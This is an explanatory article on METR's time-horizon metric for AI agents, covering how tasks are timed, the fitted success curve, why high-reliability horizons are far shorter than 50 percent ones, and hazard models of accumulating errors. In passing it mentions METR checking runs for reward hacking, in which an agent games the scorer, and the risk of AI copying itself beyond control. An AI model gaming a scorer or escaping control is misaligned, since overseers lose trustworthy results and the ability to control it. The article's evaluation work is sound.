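# The gap between 50 percent and high-reliability time horizons for AI agents

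## How AI time horizons are measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can work through a task in many steps. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. An agent that completes half of the ten-hour tasks it attempts may be reliable only on far shorter ones. A forecaster judging when a dangerous plan becomes feasible for an AI therefore has to choose which time horizon to use.

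The metric comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and give no common scale for models as different as GPT-2 and its 2025 successors. They used human working time as that scale. Safety was another reason for the metric, since a capable enough AI might develop weapons by itself or copy itself beyond human control, and many developers have promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities. The main finding was that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025.

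### Building the tasks and timing people on them

Each of METR's tasks comes with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The 2025 paper used 170 tasks. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 were software problems from HCAST, which take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems in machine learning, all rated at eight hours. In one task of about an hour, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

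METR requires a task to be a single, connected piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current figures, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

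METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary mean would give two and a half. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated that the ordinary mean would be about 25 percent higher.

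These human times are less certain than they look. For the 2025 paper, people made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and only 286 succeeded. METR leaves the failed attempts out of its averages because it says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to account for the failures and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. The doubling time, meaning how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

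Measured time horizons also depend heavily on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and that the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little or no background on the project.

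METR has enlarged the suite twice. For Time Horizon 1.1, released in January, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53 of the rest, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), reports that 29 percent of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

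By May 2026 the best models were too capable for this suite as well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) enlarged the suite again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tasks include some with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed the information from MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, the models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded the designs found none of them useful.

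### From runs to a success curve

To test a new model, METR first uses a small, separate set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite six times (about eight in the 2025 paper). Each attempt, called a run, is independent of the others. During a run, the agent works without help, within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process.

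METR counts each attempt at a task as a success or a failure. Many tasks are already scored this way. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the threshold for success at human performance, which for the RE-Bench tasks is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers then check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work, and correct the results.

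This leaves roughly a thousand successes and failures for each agent, each attached to a human time. Through them METR fits a success curve S(t), the agent's probability of success on tasks with human time t. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, the curve is

logit S(t) = α − β log₂ t

The logit of a probability S is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(S / (1 − S)), which is zero at 50 percent and about 1.39 at 80 percent. The number α shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks, so it represents the agent's general ability. Because the formula contains the logarithm of t, the log-odds of success fall by the same amount, the slope β, each time the task doubles in length, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, since otherwise many variants of one puzzle could dominate the fit.

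The time horizon at q percent, written t_q, is the human time at which the curve crosses that probability. Solving the formula gives

t_q = 2^((α − logit q) / β)

At 50 percent the logit is zero, so the 50 percent horizon, t50, is 2^(α/β). Kwa and colleagues wrote the same curve with t50 instead of α as one of its two parameters.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 and long since overtaken by later models, is a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gave METR's time horizons for the model at release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These two points determine the curve, with β about 0.56 and α about 4.0 when t is in minutes. The success rate on the curve is 98 percent for one-minute tasks, 94 percent at five minutes, 80 percent at 25 minutes, 66 percent at one hour, 50 percent at 2 hours 17 minutes, and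 26 percent at eight hours. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so GPT-5 had a fair chance of completing tasks several times longer than its 50 percent horizon and of failing tasks several times shorter.

The curve has only two parameters, so METR does not fit its upper and lower ends separately. Kwa pointed out in the note for METR that an agent that gets better at the long tasks it seldom completes can end up with a *lower* 80 percent horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible function shared by all 26 models in their data, which predicted held-out results better. They estimate that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes falls in that range, where a small change in the measured success rate moves the horizon a long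 way.

METR calculates its error bars by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs thousands of times and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. On the original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under two hours to over twenty. The larger suite narrowed that interval to about three to twelve hours. It also changed the estimates, raising METR's figure for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 with no change in the model. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent. It also depends on how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in regularization, which keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values, had cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

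Much of this error is common to all models. If the suite contains easy tasks, every horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate hardly changes. That is why Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon. The trend helps less in judging whether a particular model can carry out a particular plan, because that depends on the actual length of the model's horizon.

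### Why 50 percent became the headline figure

The choice of 50 percent comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, which defines a test-taker's ability as the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of answering correctly. METR's curve uses the same idea, with the time a task takes a human in place of difficulty. The 50 percent horizon gives the curve's position directly, while horizons at other success rates also depend on its slope, so errors in the slope affect them.

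The 50 percent horizon is also comparatively easy to estimate. Around that success rate, an agent succeeds and fails often, so one faulty task makes little difference. At high success rates, failures are rare, so a broken scorer or an unfair instruction can cause a large share of them. METR says it does not publish a 99 percent horizon because of this sensitivity and because it would need many more tasks.

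Kwa and colleagues calculated the 80 percent horizon to check whether the growth rate depended on their choice of 50 percent. They found that it did not. The 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, but it doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 for the 50 percent horizon. Kwa later called the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The 50 percent threshold was a sensible choice for measuring the speed of progress, but the reasoning behind it does not assume that succeeding half the time is useful in any real job. People who quote the 50 percent horizon as the length of task that AI "can do" are giving it a meaning that METR did not.

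### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, not how long the agent works by itself. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up piece by piece. An agent that has worked for eight hours has not shown an eight-hour horizon either, since a person may have been able to finish the same task in much less time.

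An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours fails half its runs on two-hour tasks, so the horizon does not mean that an employer can hand over all work of two hours or less. The failures are not spread evenly across tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether a 50 percent chance of success is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it. In a note for METR, Kwa wrote that some jobs need a success rate of 98 percent or higher because reliability is critical and the result is hard to check.

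An agent's success depends on the kind of task as well as its length. METR's original tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained and has a clear test of success. When METR's researchers applied the method to other domains, they found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes factors such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even when the human time was the same. Most two-hour office jobs are messy in this sense, because they depend on earlier conversations and other people and have no automatic scorer.

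## How much shorter the high-reliability horizons are

If a job has to succeed 90 or 99 percent of the time, the relevant horizon is well to the left of the 50 percent point on the success curve. The distance between them depends only on the curve's slope β. The shallower the curve, the wider the range of task lengths over which success falls from 99 to 50 percent.

### From the slope to the ratio

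In its note of March 2026, METR writes the success curve with the natural logarithm of task length instead of the logarithm to base 2, which makes the formulas simpler:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = β (ln t50 − ln t)

On this scale GPT-5's slope of 0.56 per doubling becomes 0.81, because a factor of two is only 0.69 units of natural logarithm. Every β below is on the natural scale. Setting S to q and t to t_q, and then taking exponentials of both sides, gives

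t_q / t50 = ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

The horizon ratio is the reciprocal of the same expression, t50 / t_q = (q / (1 − q))^(1/β). The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80 percent, 9 to 1 at 90 percent and 99 to 1 at 99 percent, so the ratios are 4^(1/β), 9^(1/β) and 99^(1/β).

| Slope β | t50/t80 | t50/t90 | t50/t99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.86 | 5 | 13 | about 207 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 38 | about 2,060 |

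With a slope of 1, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. A slope of 0.86 gives the fivefold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons that METR found in its first models. An agent with that slope and a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of two hours, a 90 percent horizon of 47 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of just under three minutes.

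On a logistic curve, t50/t99 equals t50/t80 raised to the power 3.31, so a small error in the measured gap at 80 percent produces a large error in the implied gap at 99 percent. If the gap at 80 percent is sixfold instead of fivefold, the gap at 99 percent is 380-fold instead of 207-fold.

The agent's general ability, α, has dropped out of the formula, so an error that stretches every human task time by the same factor stretches the 50 and 80 percent horizons equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. According to the same reanalysis, ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that differ from task to task do affect the ratio, because they change the slope.

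### The measured pairs

The fivefold gap dates from the first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), which described the 80 percent horizons as "roughly 5x shorter" than the 50 percent horizons. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR wrote that the 80 percent horizons of models from the next six months might be "around 4X lower" than their 50 percent horizons, unless robustness improved significantly.

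In the pairs below, most of the 50 percent horizons and intervals for the original suite come from METR's comparison of its two suites. tdo posted the 80 percent horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the 80 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 model, METR's March note gives a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50 percent figure is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the 80 percent figure was calculated from METR's published runs with METR's fitting code.

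| Model | Suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Original, 170 tasks | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) | 30 min (9 min to 1 h 20 min) | 5.4 |
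| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | about 3 h | at least 5 |

The ratio stayed between four and six for the first four models and then doubled. Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was almost 1.8 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but its 80 percent horizon was slightly shorter. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". In early 2026, commentators on LessWrong noticed that the two horizons seemed to have stopped rising together, and one called it a big trend break. Others thought the two Opus 4.5 figures were within measurement error. METR describes the trends at 50 and 80 percent as "very similar" and expects similar trends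 at higher success rates.

The intervals are consistent with either view. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval for the 80 percent horizon runs from nine to 80 minutes, a factor of almost nine, while the interval for the 50 percent horizon spans a factor of less than five. Dividing the ends of one interval by the ends of the other would exaggerate the uncertainty in the ratio, since both horizons come from the same runs on the same tasks. But an apparent doubling of the ratio in two models from one company is weak evidence of a general change, especially when the fitting method can produce such a doubling by itself.

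### How results on long tasks change the slope

Suppose an agent attempts tasks of 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes equally often and succeeds on 90, 60 and 20 percent of its attempts, respectively. A logistic curve fits these results exactly. It gives a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 48 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 28 minutes, a ratio of 5.9.

Suppose a new model succeeds on 35 percent of the 1,000-minute tasks and does exactly as well as before on the others. The best-fitting curve is now shallower. The 50 percent horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, the 80 percent horizon has fallen to 26 minutes, and the ratio is 10.8. This is the flattening that Kwa described. To rise at the long end, the curve drops at the short end, where it now predicts 88 percent success instead of the 90 percent observed. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the actual change from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

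Results on a few tasks can change a model's measured horizon substantially. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, success rates on four of the eight-hour RE-Bench problems rose from 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent to 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. These problems are public. When METR left out all the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR traced almost all of Opus 4.6's gain over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks to RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The problems all involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at. So the improvement was probably real, but it was on one kind of long task, and the fitted curve raised the predicted success rate on long tasks of every kind.

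The suite provides little data from long tasks to correct this. None of its tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" by February. A shallow curve predicts many successes on tasks of 50 or 100 hours, but the suite has no tasks of that length for the agent to fail.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. One failure on a task lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gave the task a 99.9 percent chance of success, but by only 3.5 if it gave 97 percent. A few careless errors on one-minute tasks can therefore make a shallower curve fit better. To test the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly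 better, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the ratio between the two horizons dropped from about ten to a little over four.

### The regularization error of March 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR's software also made every curve shallower than the data warranted. It subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the likelihood, which pulled each slope towards zero. Each flattened curve still had to match the agent's overall success rate, so it pivoted around the middle of the suite. This lengthened the 50 percent horizons of strong models, which lie to the right of the pivot, and usually shortened those of weak models. It generally made 80 percent horizons too short, especially for earlier models.

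Both errors widened the gap for recent models. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6, from February, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 percent and 63 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of almost 14. The correction lowered the ratio to about ten. The table's figures for the original suite all predate the correction, so their ratios, including the 10.7 for Opus 4.5, are probably somewhat too high as well.

### Errors in the human times

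The correction did not remove the flattening caused by wrong task lengths. If the suite lists a 20-minute task as taking two hours, an agent that completes it appears to be good at two-hour tasks. If the suite lists an hour-long task as taking ten minutes, an agent that fails it appears to struggle with ten-minute tasks. Both kinds of error weaken the measured relation between length and success, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR estimates that 80 percent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of the estimates it uses for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. The lengths listed for the longest tasks also probably include more overestimates than underestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated.

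To estimate the horizons without this noise, METR used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added more random error to the task lengths, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of error, and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extended that trend back to zero error. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 with several versions of the logistic curve.

| Version of the curve | Ratio before | 50% horizon without noise | 80% horizon without noise | Ratio without noise |
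|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's own slope | about 10 | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Own slope, success capped at 99.5% | about 9 | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Own slope, private tasks only | about 8 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5.2 |
| One slope for all models | 5.2 | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |

The ratio ranged from five to ten before the adjustment and is between five and six in all four versions after it. The versions share many of the same runs and the same assumptions about noise, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The extrapolation is also very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it believes the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. Still, the adjustment suggests that much of the apparent widening came from wrong task lengths.

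### Whether every model has the same ratio

If models differed much in slope, curves with a separate slope for each model should predict new results better than curves that share one slope. METR tested this by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, refitting the curves and predicting the missing results. Predictions improved as METR pulled each model's slope closer to the average, and a single shared slope gave the best predictions of any version it tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison, and the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

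If all models share a slope, they also share the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the horizon at any higher reliability. METR estimates this ratio at about 5.2 for 80 percent reliability, and the logistic formula then gives roughly 240 for 99 percent. The comparison shows that, with about 230 tasks, estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. It does not prove that all models have the same slope, because a real difference could be too small for the suite to detect.

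Even a common slope would not make the ratio exactly constant, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. A model whose 80 percent horizon falls near the start of that stretch has a large ratio. A slight gain in ability then moves that horizon across the whole stretch, and the ratio shrinks although the model's reliability has barely changed. The 80 percent horizons of the models from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 all lie inside the stretch, between 20 and 30 minutes, so their ratios are a poor guide to the ratio for models whose 80 percent horizons are several hours long.

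The 50 percent horizon has probably stayed about five times as long as the 80 percent horizon. The measurements that suggest a widening gap come from models near the limit of the task suite, where the fitted success curve is most likely to be shallow. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, does not clearly continue the widening, although its 50 percent horizon is too long for that suite to measure reliably. A tenfold ratio remains possible for particular models. For example, heavy training on long optimization problems could improve an agent on long tasks without making it more dependable on short ones, which would actually flatten its success curve.

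The uncertainty matters more as horizons grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that after METR enlarged its suite in November 2026, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, the 80 percent horizon is eight hours with a fivefold ratio and four hours with a tenfold ratio. The logistic formula then gives a 99 percent horizon of about 12 minutes in the fivefold case and about one minute in the tenfold case. Both 99 percent figures depend on the logistic shape, and a different curve through the same 50 and 80 percent points could reach 99 percent at a very different task length.

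## How the chance of failure builds up during a task

A long task is a series of steps, and an agent that makes a serious enough mistake on any of them fails the whole task. Longer tasks have more steps, so the chance of success falls with length even if no step gets harder. This is the first cause of the gap between the 50 percent horizon and the horizons at higher success rates.

### A constant hazard

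Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took a simple model of this process from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of task length, given none so far. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that an agent's hazard stays the same from the start of a task to the end. Success then falls exponentially with length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life:

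S(t) = 2^(−t/t50)

Task length is still measured in human time here, so the hazard is the risk of failure per minute of work a person would need, however fast the agent goes. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute subtasks, as long as every subtask has to succeed and they fail independently.

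Setting S to q and taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ q = −t_q/t50, and therefore

t_q = t50 · log₂(1/q)

If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the ratio of an agent's 50 percent horizon to its horizon at success rate q, t50/t_q, is 1/log₂(1/q). This ratio is about 3 at 80 percent, 7 at 90 percent, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. At high success rates, cutting the permitted chance of failure by a factor of ten shortens the horizon by about the same factor. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes, a 99 percent horizon of just under nine minutes and a 99.9 percent horizon of 52 seconds.

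Ord drew exponential curves through METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent. The ratio between these is about 4, compared with 3.1 for an exponential curve, a difference that Ord considered within the margin of error. Noise is a less convincing explanation in light of later measurements, from which METR estimates a ratio of 5.2 for all models together.

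If the hazard is constant during a task, halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. METR found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at nearly the same rate, as we would expect if newer models make fewer fatal errors throughout a task. This kind of progress lengthens the 99 percent horizon but doesn't change its ratio to the 50 percent horizon.

### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. With t50 as one of its parameters, the curve is

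S(t) = 2^(−(t/t50)^κ)

The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if the shape parameter κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Hamilton's estimates of κ, which were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

Solving for the horizon gives t_q = t50 · (log₂(1/q))^(1/κ), so each ratio is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/κ. The table compares these ratios with those of a logistic curve that has METR's shared ratio of 5.2 at 80 percent.

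| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.9 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 8.1 | 23 | 14 |
| 99% | 69 | 110 | 1,160 | about 240 |
| 99.9% | 693 | about 1,430 | about 54,000 | about 3,700 |

An agent with a falling hazard fails more short tasks than an agent with the same 50 percent horizon and a constant hazard, because more of its risk comes near the beginning. For example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours fails 0.12 percent of one-minute tasks if its hazard is constant. If its hazard falls with κ at 0.6, it fails 1.5 percent of them, about 13 times as many, and its 99 percent horizon is only 31 seconds. The falling hazard helps on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, where the same agent completes 20 percent of 40-hour tasks, compared with 6 percent under a constant hazard.

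Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The values of κ clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed over the years, while the overall level of the hazard had fallen. With κ fixed, a lower hazard still lengthens the horizons at all success rates by the same factor, but halving it at κ = 0.6 multiplies them by 3.2, compared with two under a constant hazard rate. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated κ was similar to that of other models, because the wide gap between its two horizons should have meant a low κ.

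The figure for people is hard to take literally. METR's timed workers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 0.4 percent. (Ord's essay gives 6.25 percent, which is the value at six hours.) A Weibull curve with κ at 0.37 fits the long tasks well, giving 22 percent at 12 hours, but it also implies that people reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. People in METR's data often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. The data also combine people of different ability, which makes the hazard appear to fall even if each person's is constant.

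It is also unclear whether the Weibull curve is the right one for agents. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, and notes that it puts the 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. Much of that difference comes from how each curve fits the middle of the data. If both curves pass through the same 50 and 80 percent horizons, with the first 5.2 times as long as the second, the 50 percent horizon is about 470 times the 99 percent horizon under the Weibull and about 240 times under the logistic.

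### What a small gain per step is worth

Researchers can test the idea of accumulating errors more directly by giving models tasks with a known number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with the simplest case, in which a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. It then completes n steps with probability p^n, and the number of steps it can complete with probability q is

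n_q ≈ ln q / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% | Steps at 80% | Steps at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change the score on a single-step test, but it makes every horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks therefore give a false impression of slowing progress. The same arithmetic makes high-reliability horizons very short. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step can do only one step if the whole task has to succeed 99 percent of the time.

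An experiment tested whether real models behave this way, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the task without reasoning before they answered. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a correct total less than half the time.

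Models that write out their reasoning do far better. In another version of the task, Sinha and colleagues gave the model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, managed at most six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, 2,176 steps at 80 percent would mean one error in roughly 10,000 steps, and a 99 percent horizon of about 98 steps. These models are now more than a year old, and their successors can probably handle much longer lists.

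### Errors that make further errors more likely

The product rule p^n assumes that every step has the same chance of failure. In the running-total task, however, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so a long conversation lowers accuracy even without earlier mistakes. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so mistakes in the conversation make further mistakes more likely.

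Larger models largely overcame the problem of length, but self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Reasoning before each answer removed it. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for current agents, nearly all of which reason. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20 to 48 percent looked like self-conditioning, although they could not test the cause.

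In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that models that do reason depart from the product rule in a different way. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including reversing lists, adding long numbers and moving the disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The product rule fitted poorly because accuracy stayed close to 100 percent up to a certain length and then dropped quickly.

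Their explanation is that small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text relevant to each step, build up as the text gets longer. The model writes a wrong symbol only when the accumulated inaccuracy passes a threshold. The resulting formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

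S(n) = 1 − exp(−1/(r n²))

On this curve, the 50 percent horizon is only 1.5 times as long as the 80 percent horizon and 2.6 times as long as the 99 percent horizon. The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt specified a single method, the formula fitted those results too.

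Two more studies from 2026 found that the hazard rises. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analyzed 10,664 runs by nine models, all small or old by current standards, on four artificial tasks. A curve of the form p^n fit best of three candidates in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Accuracy fell most steeply on a task in which the agent follows a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87 percent of chains of eight and 13 percent of chains of 16. Under the product rule, 87 percent at eight links would mean 76 percent at 16. The published percentages are consistent with only 15 attempts at each length, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

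Zhao's experiments tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The model had to work through a chain of simple sums, each starting from the previous result, and the first half of each 48-step problem was identical to its 24-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it went on to step 48. Accuracy on the first 24 steps was also lower in the longer task in three further experiments with new problems, one of them with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (fragments of text). The longer lists accounted for about half of the drop for gpt-oss-20b.

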